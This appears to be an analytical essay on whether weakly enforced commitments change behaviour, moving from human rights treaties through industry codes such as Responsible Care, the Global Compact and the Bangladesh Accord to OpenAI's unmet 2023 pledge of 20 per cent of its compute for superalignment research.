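John Meyer, who had developed the original theory of decoupling with Brian Rowan, joined Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui to ask why such governments ratify at all. Their 2008 paper, *International Human Rights Law and the Politics of Legitimation*, examined the states that the State Department and Amnesty rated as extreme abusers in 2002. Of these, 68 per cent had ratified the Convention against Torture, 86 per cent the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and all the convention against racial discrimination.

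Hafner-Burton and colleagues argue that ratification gives a government legitimacy with few consequences. A government criticized for torture needs approval more than one with a clean record, and governments have seen others break these treaties with little penalty. Domestic opponents pose a greater risk because they can quote the treaty at home and appeal to the committees, but a ruler with no effective opposition can ignore that risk. The researchers therefore expected that, among repressive governments, those with the fewest domestic constraints would be the most likely to sign.

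Tunisia and Malaysia illustrate the idea. Zine El Abidine Ben Ali took power in Tunisia in 1987, ratified the Convention against Torture the next year and set up a human rights commission. International criticism died down, and in the 1990s he increased repression. Mahathir Mohamad's government in Malaysia also used force against its opponents, but it had to win elections. It ratified only two of the main treaties, and observers thought it feared the opposition would use them against it.

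The statistical support is narrower than these cases suggest, and the pattern may hold only for the most violent governments. The 2008 study scores repression from 2 to 10 and constraints on the ruler from 1 to 7. In the version that adjusts for the year, each extra step of constraint changes the log odds of having ratified any treaty by 0.680 − 0.096 × repression. More constraint therefore lowers the odds of ratification only when repression is above about 7. Without the adjustment, it does so only when repression is above 9.

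### Monitors who became stricter

All of these studies depend heavily on monitors' reports, and the way monitors compile them may have changed. Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, argued that Amnesty and the State Department had come to look harder for abuse, look in more places, and count more acts as abuse. If so, a country that treats its prisoners the same way for thirty years will receive steadily worse scores, and one that improves may appear not to have changed.

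This matters for treaties because most country-years after ratification are recent. Suppose a country's police behave identically from 1980 to 2000. Monitors give the country a 4 in the 1980s and a 3 in the 1990s, where a higher score means better conduct, because they now hear about beatings they used to miss. If the government ratified the torture convention in 1990, a researcher will wrongly conclude that its conduct worsened by a point after ratification.

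Fariss estimated each country's true level of respect for human rights as a hidden quantity, or latent variable. A country gets a given score when its hidden level passes a threshold. Earlier researchers in effect used the same thresholds for every year, but Fariss let the thresholds for monitors' reports change over time. If the thresholds for every source could change, nobody could tell stricter monitoring from worse government conduct. He therefore kept them fixed for records of mass killings and similar events, which researchers compile afterwards from many sources and correct as evidence emerges. Contrary to earlier findings, respect for human rights improved over time on the resulting scores, and countries that had ratified the Convention against Torture did better than those that had not.

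David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov objected in 2018 that the upward trend came almost entirely from the killing records. When they replaced the data on torture, political imprisonment and other lesser abuses with random numbers, they got the same trend. When they gave every kind of abuse a similar influence on the result, the trend disappeared. A fall in mass killing is a great improvement, but it doesn't show that the police torture fewer prisoners. Fariss replied that the critique contained factual errors and offered little evidence that the monitors' standard had stayed the same.

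Figures in a 2005 study by Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui suggest that the State Department wrote more about torture after a country ratified the convention. Across 14 countries, the average section on torture grew from 256 words three years before ratification to 551 about three years after. It became longer in 11 of the countries, including all eight whose repression score was the same at both dates. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui nevertheless concluded that there was no systematic change. The sample is small, and longer reports need not produce harsher scores.

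A simpler correction is to compare countries only with others in the same year, which removes any change in strictness that affects them all equally. When Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui did this, in a model that also left out the country's earlier score, the coefficient on the number of treaties shrank from −0.069 to −0.034, with a standard error of 0.024, and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The claim that ratification goes with worse conduct is therefore fragile even in the data that produced it. Fariss's positive result depends on a stronger assumption, that records of killings are a good guide to abuses that leave fewer traces.

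The standard can also change in the other direction. In August 2025 the State Department published country reports that were far shorter than before and left out whole categories of abuse. Anyone who scores them by the old rules could record improvements that did not happen.

### Compliance with undemanding treaties

Statistics on treaties in general used to look much more encouraging. The lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes, the leading figures of the managerial school, argued in *The New Sovereignty* (1995) that states usually keep their agreements. Hathaway summarises their three reasons: following an established rule saves officials from deciding each case afresh, governments negotiate treaties that suit their interests, and officials generally feel that they ought to obey the law. When states do break a treaty, the managerial school blames unclear wording, a lack of capacity or the time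 it takes to make changes. It recommends clarifying the rules, publishing each state's performance, settling disputes and helping struggling states, with little use of punishment.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that good compliance may show only that a treaty required little. Suppose the nine coastal states in the ferry example agree to inspect each ferry once every ten years, when they all already do so every five. The states would comply perfectly without any enforcement, and the agreement would change nothing. In the deterrence condition, *c* is zero, so states comply even if *q* is zero.

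States choose which treaties to write and join, and they tend to choose commitments they would have met anyway. Downs and his co-authors measured a treaty's depth by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties give each state more to gain by cheating, so they need larger penalties. A high rate of compliance with shallow treaties therefore does not show what would happen if states signed a deep one without penalties.

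The managerial school answers that interests aren't fixed before a treaty exists, because negotiations, reporting and repeated criticism can change what governments want. It adds that states depend on so many agreements that a reputation for breaking them would hurt any state. Demanding treaties do sometimes succeed, as the Montreal Protocol did. But that treaty included money for poorer members and trade restrictions against non-members, so its success doesn't show that persuasion alone would have been enough.

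Human rights treaties are hard for both camps to explain. They require little change from Norway but a great deal from a government that relies on torture. The selection argument correctly predicts that such a government won't comply without penalties, but it doesn't predict that the government will join. Downs and his co-authors were thinking mainly of agreements in which each side gives something up to get something from the other. A government that tortures its own citizens takes nothing from its treaty partners, so they have little reason to retaliate.

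Hathaway designed part of her study to test the managerial school. She chose areas in which the law was fairly clear and, except for women's political equality, the state controlled the conduct in question. She followed countries for decades to allow time for change. Where a treaty's meaning was seriously disputed, she accepted the governments' reading, so she did not count punishments under Islamic law as torture. Violations were still common, and unclear wording and delay can explain only some of them. Her design dealt less well with states' limited capacity to comply.

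### Governments that cannot keep their promise

A president can ban torture quickly, but stopping it takes much longer. Police officers who have always beaten suspects to get confessions need to learn other ways to investigate crimes. Judges have to reject forced confessions, and independent inspectors have to visit the cells. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui also point out that leaders who want reform often meet resistance from other powerful people and from junior officials used to the old methods.

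The sociologist Wade Cole argued in *Mind the Gap* (2015) that many governments break human rights treaties mainly because they lack the capacity to implement them, not because they never meant to comply. He found that ratification did more good in countries with effective bureaucracies. If he is right, some of the governments behind an average effect near zero tried to comply and failed.

Lack of state capacity explains some abuses better than others. It could plausibly explain why police in a poor province still beat suspects ten years after ratification, but it is a poor explanation for keeping a newspaper editor in prison, since releasing a prisoner takes hardly any capacity. A competent bureaucracy can also make repression more efficient if the government wants that. One way to separate will from capacity would be to check whether a government improves first in the areas where improvement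 requires little capacity. This is hard to see in the usual five-step scores because they combine murder, torture and political imprisonment.

### Courts and people who can use the treaty

In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), the political scientist Beth Simmons argued that researchers should have looked for enforcement within countries. Other governments rarely punish a state for mistreating its own people, but those people have strong reasons to act. Simmons described three ways a treaty can help them. It can put an issue before a legislature that would otherwise have ignored it, give lawyers an argument to use in court, and encourage people to organise because their government has recognised their claim.

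These routes should matter little in stable democracies, which protect most of the rights already, or in firm dictatorships, where judges take orders and organising is dangerous. The largest effects should appear in countries that have some experience of democracy but have not secured it. Simmons found this pattern for torture, among other rights. The pattern is compatible with the discouraging averages. Suppose 150 states ratify a treaty, 40 of them improve by half a point on a five-point scale, and the rest don't change. The average improvement is 0.13 points, which is easy to miss in noisy data.

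Yonatan Lupu's *Best Evidence* (2013) helps explain why the results differ between rights. Lupu found that the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights improved respect for freedom of speech, association and religion but had no detectable effect on torture or political killing. A sympathetic court helps most when the violation is easy to see, such as a written order closing a newspaper. Torture in a police cell leaves much less evidence for a judge to examine, and the police can often intimidate the witnesses.

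Selection is also a problem for Simmons's account. A country moving towards democracy may ratify treaties and reduce torture for the same reason. Researchers try to isolate the treaty's effect by using factors that influence ratification but don't otherwise affect torture, such as how many neighbouring states have ratified. This works only if neighbours' ratifications don't also reflect a regional move towards democracy, and they often do.

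The evidence is strongest against the idea that ratification by itself reforms the most brutal governments. The claims that treaties make repression worse and that they generally reduce it are both uncertain, because each depends on how the researcher treats changes in the monitors. Treaties probably have a small effect on average, with real gains in countries where judges, voters and campaigners can act on the promise without the government's permission.

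## What industry codes achieve with and without inspection

Companies also sign commitments with weak enforcement, and the effect of inspection is easier to see in their codes than in human rights treaties. Some codes have outside inspectors and others don't, and the US chemical industry's code has operated both with and without them. Researchers can also measure pollution more directly than torture.

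### The chemical industry's code after Bhopal

In December 1984 gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Chemical companies in Canada introduced a code called Responsible Care soon afterwards. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, who studied the Canadian programme.

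The American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted its version of the code in October 1989. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), the best-known test of whether the code worked, reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Polls showed that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so an accident at a careless company could damage a careful one's reputation.

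Every member of the association had to accept ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what companies had to organise but set no targets for results. The pollution code required an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy it by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress annually and submitted a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code, but it never had. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This leniency was only partly a choice, because antitrust law limited how far competitors could go in punishing each other.

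### How members' pollution compared

King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a government database in which American factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their sample covered about 1,500 companies with 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. Responsible Care had 130 members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and they owned about a third of the plants.

King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, because simply adding up pounds of emissions would treat a food colouring like a poison gas. Each chemical's weight is one divided by the smallest spill, in pounds, that a company must report to the authorities. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.

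King and Lenox then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit that year. If similar plants emit 100 weighted units and one emits 140, that plant is 40 units dirtier than expected. They put these differences on a common scale and averaged them across each company's plants to get the company's score. A company improved if its score fell from one year to the next.

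Members improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year (standard error 0.014). This difference is small, about a ninth of the standard deviation in companies' yearly improvement. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, the estimate was −0.070 and no longer statistically significant, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.148 to 0.008. This second estimate depends only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. There is therefore only weak evidence that membership slowed companies' improvement, and hardly any that it helped.

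The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rate rose by about two. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have had more effect on companies outside it, by drawing critics' attention to them. A trade association that published only its members' falling emissions would have given a very misleading picture of its influence.

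### Joining for cover

Companies with dirtier plants than their competitors were more likely to be members. King and Lenox think these companies had the most to gain from looking like everyone else. If outsiders can't tell how well each member behaves, the code works as a "smoke screen" for the worst of them. It also offers a kind of insurance, because after an accident a member can claim it was following accepted practice.

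Economists distinguish two problems with industry codes, and *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses both. Adverse selection means the wrong companies join. Moral hazard means companies make less effort after joining because nobody checks. Screening applicants remedies the first problem, and inspecting members remedies the second.

Members were dirtier than non-members, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that companies joined to shield their reputations. The association made Responsible Care a condition of membership, but many of its 1990 members had joined before the code existed, so they can't have joined to hide behind it. Companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test. They were also dirtier than non-members, but only by a borderline margin, and so were the companies that left. King and Lenox found no sign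 that dirty companies rushed to join or that clean ones left to protect their reputations. They also acknowledge that members may look dirtier because they reported their emissions more honestly.

### What outside certification changed

Terry Yosie of the American Chemistry Council replied in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the council had replaced the programme's old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification. From 2005 the council required every member to have independent auditors certify its management system. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox had directly helped the programme achieve its promise.

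It is doubtful that Responsible Care's certification requirement reduced pollution. Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, cite a 2013 draft which reported that members began to pollute less than non-members once the audits started. But the abstract of the finished article, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado's *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, reports no statistically discernible effect on average. The study covers 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compares members' plants with others before and after the audits began. The later result should take precedence, and anyone who cites Responsible Care as proof that audits work is probably relying on the draft.

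Accidents are another measure, since Bhopal was the reason for the code. Li, Khanna and Vidovic examined 1,136 facilities over the same years in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* and found no significant effect on accidents either. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Companies may also have begun preparing for their audits before 2005, which would make the change at that date look smaller than it was.

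A means-ends gap could explain both results. The auditors certify a management system, meaning its plans, responsibilities and records, so a company with a modest target and good paperwork can pass without reducing its emissions. Certificates for other management standards have a mixed record too. Berliner and Prakash cite research showing that American plants that adopted ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, complied better with air pollution law, but also research showing that certified British plants did no better than uncertified ones.

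Customers seem to have some influence on how seriously a company takes its certificate. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that certified firms in China chose their level of compliance according to what their customers wanted, how closely those customers monitored them and what penalties they expected. All of these firms had passed an audit, so the audit alone didn't determine how they behaved.

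The American Chemistry Council's figures can't show what its industry code achieves with or without inspection. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) showed a 2 per cent increase in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017, but 14 per cent more facilities were reporting them. The 2025 edition showed a 6 per cent reduction since 2017. The 2024 edition also listed cuts in total emissions of sulphur and nitrogen oxides, whereas the 2025 edition listed cuts in emissions of these gases relative to output. According to both editions, outside auditors visit nearly 1,200 facilities. Neither edition compared members with other companies.

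King and Lenox contrast the chemical code with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American utilities set up after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The political scientist Joseph Rees credited the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. It inspects its members' plants, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close them. The institute had twice given the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the commission ordered a shutdown. Rees's evidence is a single case, and nuclear utilities were few and faced little competition. Still, the nuclear code had an inspector whose findings could lead to a plant's closure, and Responsible Care has never had one.

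### Promises to self-police under air pollution law

In 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency introduced its Audit Policy, under which companies can receive much lower penalties if they look for their own violations, report them promptly and fix them. In effect, a company that uses the policy commits to policing itself, but the agency can't easily see whether it continues after the first case is closed.

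In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied which industrial facilities followed through on their commitments to self-regulate. The facilities were subject to the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, and the study covered 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely monitored both them and their competitors. Monitoring competitors may matter because managers who spend money on compliance want to know that their rivals are doing the same.

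Facilities were also more likely to follow through when they had committed themselves without an explicit threat of punishment. Short and Toffel reconcile this with the finding on surveillance by explaining that some managers want to obey the law, and that regulators can strengthen or undermine that motive. Regular inspection reassures these managers that the law is serious. A direct threat attracts companies that mainly want the lower penalty, and they have less reason to continue once they have it. Regulators may also threaten the companies they already suspect, in which case the threat would not be the cause of those companies' reluctance.

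Facilities with a poor record of compliance were significantly less likely to keep their promise to regulate themselves. This weakens the case for using self-regulation to reform them, and it fits King and Lenox's worry about who gains most from a code that nobody checks. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can add to ordinary enforcement but can't replace it.

### The United Nations Global Compact

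The Global Compact, which the United Nations launched in 2000, is open to companies in any industry. A company joins by sending a letter in which its chief executive supports the Compact's principles, now ten, on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. It must then report its progress each year, but nobody verifies the reports. The designers wanted companies to learn from each other and absorb shared standards. Georg Kell, the Compact's executive director, said in 2010 that it "does not make judgments".

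The Compact expelled 657 companies in 2014, according to Arent Fox's *UN Global Compact Announces Its Expulsion of Business Participants*. Those expelled in the second half of the year had failed to file a report for two years running. Before a 2009 rule change, a company could go four years without filing. The sanction therefore enforces symbolic compliance, since it depends on whether a company files reports, not on whether it pollutes.

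Berliner and Prakash followed 2,950 American companies, 42 of them members, from 2000 to 2010. They used ratings from a firm that advises investors and gives each company points for "strengths" and "concerns". Strengths are mostly cheap to earn. A company can get one by adopting a human rights policy or setting up a recycling programme, whether or not the programme achieves much. Concerns include hazardous waste, substantial emissions and major disputes over labour in the supply chain, which are expensive to fix. Earlier researchers had found that the environmental concerns correlated with actual pollution and breaches of regulation, but the strengths did not.

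Companies choose whether to join a code, just as governments choose whether to join a treaty. Berliner and Prakash therefore compared the change in each member's scores after joining with the change among non-members over the same years. They repeated the comparison after matching each member to five non-members of similar size and profits, and again after matching each member to five non-members from the same broad sector. The table gives the estimated effect of membership in standard deviations. A rise in concerns means worse conduct.

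| Comparison group | Strengths | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| All non-members | +1.45 | +0.71 |
| Non-members of similar size and profits | +0.96 | +0.49 |
| Similar non-members in the same sector | +0.89 | +0.36 |

These effects sound large partly because most companies had no points for either strengths or concerns. In raw numbers, membership was associated with about one additional strength and half an additional concern. Members did more of the things that cost little, but their more expensive problems also grew.

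Berliner and Prakash conclude that members benefited from the Compact's reputation while shirking the costly work. Journalists and campaigners may look harder at companies that join, and so find more to complain about, so Berliner and Prakash allowed for this in a separate model. In that model, members' strengths appeared to receive more attention than other companies' strengths, but their concerns did not, and the main result held. However, the model couldn't allow for every fixed difference between companies.

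A more serious difficulty is that companies that already had more concerns were likelier to join, perhaps because they could see more trouble coming. To deal with this, Berliner and Prakash also estimated the effect using only the part of membership they could predict from how many other companies in the same sector had joined. They see no plausible way for other companies' membership to affect a company's conduct except by leading it to join. But a sector-wide scandal could push many companies into the Compact and raise all their concern scores at once. With only 42 members in the sample, a few such cases would matter. The results give good reason to doubt that the Compact improved costly conduct, and weaker reason to think that joining made it worse.

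### Two responses to Rana Plaza

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them workers in its five garment factories. Inspectors working for Western clothing companies had audited factories in the building before the collapse, but their audits did not cover structural safety. Two groups of companies then set up five-year inspection programmes.

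More than 200 companies, mostly European, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two global union federations and several Bangladeshi unions. Companies and unions had equal numbers of seats on its steering committee, and a representative of the International Labour Organization chaired it. Companies funded the Accord according to how much they bought from Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year each. They had to stop buying from factories that refused repairs, and to negotiate terms that let the other factories afford the repairs. If a company broke these promises, the unions could take it to binding arbitration and then ask a court in its home country to enforce the award.

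The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety had fewer than 30 members, mostly North American, including Walmart and Gap. Each member paid up to $1 million a year. Members also agreed to stop buying from unsafe factories, but helping factories pay for repairs was largely voluntary. Unions were not parties to the agreement and couldn't bring a case under it. The Alliance could expel a member or pursue unpaid fees.

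| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Factories covered at a time | About 1,600 | About 700 |
| Repairs reported complete | About 85% by mid-2018, over 90% by 2020 | 93% by the end of 2018 |
| Factories cut off from members' orders | More than 100 | 178 |
| Arbitration cases against companies | Two, both settled | None known |
| Sums paid in settlements | $2.3m in one case, undisclosed in the other | None |

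The unions brought both cases in 2016 at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They accused two companies, whose names remain confidential, of failing to make suppliers meet repair deadlines and failing to make the repairs affordable. The arbitrators ruled in 2017 that they could hear the cases, and both companies then settled. One company paid $2.3 million, including $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories, or about $13,000 a factory. Full repairs at a factory often cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the payment mattered more as a precedent than as funding.

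### How much enforceability explains

By the two bodies' own figures, the Accord did not complete a clearly larger share of repairs than the Alliance, which suggests that binding arbitration was not the main reason for repairs. The Alliance's 93 per cent is slightly inflated because it leaves out the factories it had suspended, but the Accord also stopped counting factories that it cut off. The Accord did reach that level of repair in more than twice as many factories.

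The Accord and the Alliance are hard to compare because they overlapped. Some 300 factories supplied members of both, and the two used very similar safety standards. When one of these factories installed fire doors because the Accord insisted, the Alliance could count the doors too. Companies also chose which one to join, which makes the comparison harder. Several American retailers refused to sign the Accord because they feared lawsuits, and they also differed from European companies in their relations with unions and suppliers.

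The Accord published detailed inspection reports and repair plans for each factory. In 2016, campaign groups used them to check 175 factories that were also on the Alliance's list, and found that most of those the Alliance rated "on track" were late with important repairs. The groups had signed the Accord as witnesses, so they were not impartial, and many factories were behind the Accord's own deadlines too. But others could check the groups' claim against the same public reports.

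Both bodies shared one strong sanction, cutting a factory off from all their members' orders. They could impose it without an arbitrator, and for an owner who sold mainly to those companies, it was a very large penalty in the deterrence condition. Bangladesh's government ran a third programme for factories that supplied neither group. It had inspectors but no foreign buyers to back them, and well under half of its repairs were complete when the Alliance closed. Those factories were often smaller and poorer, which accounts for some of the difference.

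In an experiment reported in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024), the economist Laura Boudreau worked with the Alliance to enforce a Bangladeshi law on worker safety committees at a random selection from 84 supplier factories, and compared them with the rest. Random selection meant that companies did not choose their own treatment. Enforcement made factories more likely to obey the law and slightly improved measures of safety, without lowering wages or employment. Well-managed factories accounted for most of the gains. Buyers can therefore change a supplier's conduct by checking on it, even in a body whose own members face no arbitration.

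Arbitration probably affected the clothing companies more than the factories. It gave workers' representatives a way to act when a company wanted repairs but would not help to pay for them, and at least one company paid because of it. It may also have changed the behaviour of companies that never faced a case, though nobody has measured this effect. Arbitration did not oblige companies to stay, so those that joined successor agreements in 2018 and 2021 did so by choice.

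Repairs also do not guarantee safety if inspections leave out a hazard. In July 2017 a boiler explosion killed 13 people at Multifabs, a factory under the Accord. The Accord's inspections then covered structures, wiring and fire protection but not boilers, which the Accord added later.

### The codes compared

Except for Boudreau's experiment, these comparisons have the same selection problem as the treaty studies, because companies chose which code to join. The statistical corrections partly address this, but the comparison of the two Bangladeshi bodies has no equivalent correction, only the rough checks above.

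Much of the data also comes from the organisations under study. American factories estimate their own emissions for the Toxics Release Inventory, although the law requires them to report and penalises false reports. The Alliance and the Accord each counted their own repairs, but used engineers who did not work for the factories. The American Chemistry Council's yearly figures come from its members, and companies write their own reports to the Global Compact.

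| Code | Written duty | Funding | Inspector | Sanction | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Follow over 100 management practices, with no set level of emissions | Members pay their own costs | None; companies assess themselves | Expulsion, never used when King and Lenox wrote | Members improved no faster than non-members, and possibly more slowly |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Run a certified management system | Members pay their own costs | Outside auditors | Loss of certificate or membership | No clear average effect on pollution or accidents |
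| Self-policing under the Audit Policy | Find, report and fix violations | Companies pay their own costs | The companies, with regulators behind them | Ordinary legal penalties, reduced for violations reported | More follow-through under close surveillance, less among past offenders |
| Global Compact | Support ten principles and report yearly | Companies pay their own costs | None | Expulsion for not reporting | More cheap measures, no improvement in costly ones |
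| Accord | Require repairs, make them affordable and leave unsafe factories | Company fees of up to $500,000 a year | Independent engineers, with public reports | Lost orders for factories; binding arbitration for companies | Over 90% of repairs reported complete by 2020 |
| Alliance | Require repairs and leave unsafe factories | Company fees of up to $1m a year | Outside engineers | Lost orders for factories; expulsion for companies | 93% of repairs reported complete by the end of 2018 |

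## Resources and authority promised for safety work inside AI companies

Industry codes mostly tell companies how to behave, but some AI companies have also promised resources and authority for safety work, such as computing power, staff or a say over releases. These promises look easier to check than promises about conduct, because anyone with the records can count chips and people. The best-known example is OpenAI's 2023 promise to devote 20 per cent of its computing power to controlling future AI systems.

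### What OpenAI promised

The promise appears in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced the Superalignment team on 5 July. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, co-led it. The team needed a lot of computing power, or compute, because researchers in this field test their ideas by training and running large models on expensive chips.

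OpenAI gave the 20% figure twice in the announcement. In the sentence introducing the team, it dedicated the compute to "this effort". Further down, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of aligning superintelligence, called the team its main research bet, and said that many teams would contribute. It also said the team's work was in addition to OpenAI's existing work on the safety of current products such as ChatGPT.

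Leike wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

### What the team received

Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. OpenAI then closed the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other groups. A few days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team had never received anything close to the promised share, citing half a dozen unnamed people familiar with its work.

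According to these sources, the team got its compute from the company's regular budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could request more between budget meetings, but senior executives routinely turned down the team's requests. The team still published some research, including experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one. One source said the shortage of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

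The sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other directors to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever stopped working at the company, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its budget. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. On either account, the team depended on a powerful ally, like the budget specialists in Tilcsik's government agency, despite the company's public promise.

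The New Yorker published an investigation of OpenAI in April 2026, based on interviews and internal documents. According to Tech Brew's summary, the team received only about 1 to 2 per cent of the company's computing power, on its oldest hardware.

Both reports describe a large shortfall, but some of the same people may have spoken to both publications. Leike, writing publicly under his own name, made a weaker claim than either report. He said that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. None of this evidence is an audited record of compute use.

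OpenAI's exit agreements also gave former employees a reason to stay silent, because the company could take back shares they had already earned if they criticised it. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision and that OpenAI had never used it. The company later promised not to enforce its non-disparagement agreements. While the terms were in force, they made it harder for outsiders to learn whether OpenAI was keeping its other promises.

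Chips were scarce in 2023, but scarcity is a weak explanation for the shortfall because OpenAI had promised a share of the computing power it had already secured. The executives who refused the team's requests chose to use that capacity for something else. Each refusal could have been an ordinary budget decision, so the pledge could go unmet without anyone deciding to abandon it.

### How much 20 per cent comes to

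One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent each year for four years, 5 per cent a year, or a small amount at first with most of it in the fourth year. The South China Morning Post wrote that OpenAI was dedicating 20 per cent of the computing power "it has secured over the next four years", which a reader could also take to include chips the company had yet to buy.

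Suppose the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of computing a year, and the company's total capacity doubled every year, to 200, 400 and 800 units. The table shows how much computing would go to safety research under each reading.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 capacity every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
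| 5% of the 2023 capacity every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 1% of the 2023 capacity for three years, then 17% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |
| 20% of each year's total capacity | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 |

The largest total is 15 times the smallest. A fixed amount promised to safety research also becomes a smaller share of the company's computing power as that power grows. In the first row, safety research has a fifth of the computing power in the first year but only 2.5 per cent in the fourth (20 ÷ 800). In the second row, its share in the fourth year is about 0.6 per cent.

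A team that received 1.5 per cent of the company's capacity in the first year, or 1.5 units, would be 18.5 units short under the first reading, 3.5 short under the second, and slightly ahead of schedule under the third. OpenAI closed the Superalignment team after ten months, so it broke the promise under every reading if the compute was promised to that team. If the compute was promised for the research problem, whoever worked on it, OpenAI has until July 2027 to deliver.

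The age of the chips matters too. A company might have 20 old chips and 80 new ones, each of which does three times as much work as an old one. If it gives its safety researchers only the 20 old chips, they have 20 per cent of the chips but less than 8 per cent of the computing power (20 ÷ 260).

To check a promise like this, an outsider needs to know what total the percentage applies to, how much is due by what date, and what work counts towards it. Someone independent also has to see the records. United Nations dues meet these conditions. Each member owes a known sum by a known date, so India could tell the budget committee exactly how much was unpaid. OpenAI published a percentage and a number of years, but no total or yearly schedule. It must have had internal figures, because it could not have set a compute budget every quarter without them.

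### OpenAI's reply to the senators

In July 2024 five US senators wrote to Altman about safety at OpenAI. In the letter, published by Senator Brian Schatz's office, they asked what steps the company was taking to dedicate 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety research and, if it did not plan to do so, what percentage it was dedicating.

OpenAI answered that it was still keeping the promise, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Its letter said the promise had always covered safety efforts across the company, not just one team. Altman wrote on social media that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 per cent of its computing resources "to safety efforts across the entire company", NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* reports.

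The reply is partly right. In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute, so the pledge was not just a budget for the Superalignment team. But OpenAI committed the compute to aligning superintelligence, which it distinguished from its existing safety work. "Safety efforts" is a much broader category that could include filtering ChatGPT's answers or testing a new product for bias, which OpenAI would have to do anyway. Under that definition, a company could meet a 20 per cent target without giving any more compute to the research it had announced.

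The period also changed, from four years in the announcement to "multi-year" in the letter. OpenAI could have changed the commitment by openly revising it before the deadline. Instead, it presented the broader version as what it had meant all along, so the 2023 text remains the fair standard for judging the company.

By that standard, a policy-practice gap very probably existed during the team's ten months. Whether the gap has lasted since then depends on how much compute OpenAI has given to superintelligence alignment elsewhere in the company, and the reply included no figure for that.

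### Safety work after the team closed

A company can close a safety team without doing less safety work. Several AI safety experts told The Information in 2024 that separating the Superalignment team from the rest of OpenAI's research might have been a mistake from the start. A separate team can make good discoveries that the people building the next model never use, a means-ends gap that giving the team more chips would not fix.

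After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said they wanted to put more emphasis on testing the models OpenAI was developing and less on theoretical ways to make future ones safe. A spokesperson said the company's preparedness team, which assesses severe risks from its models, had the full support of top executives, the Sun Journal reported. In February 2026 OpenAI hired a new head of preparedness from its rival Anthropic, and Altman said he would "sleep better tonight", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

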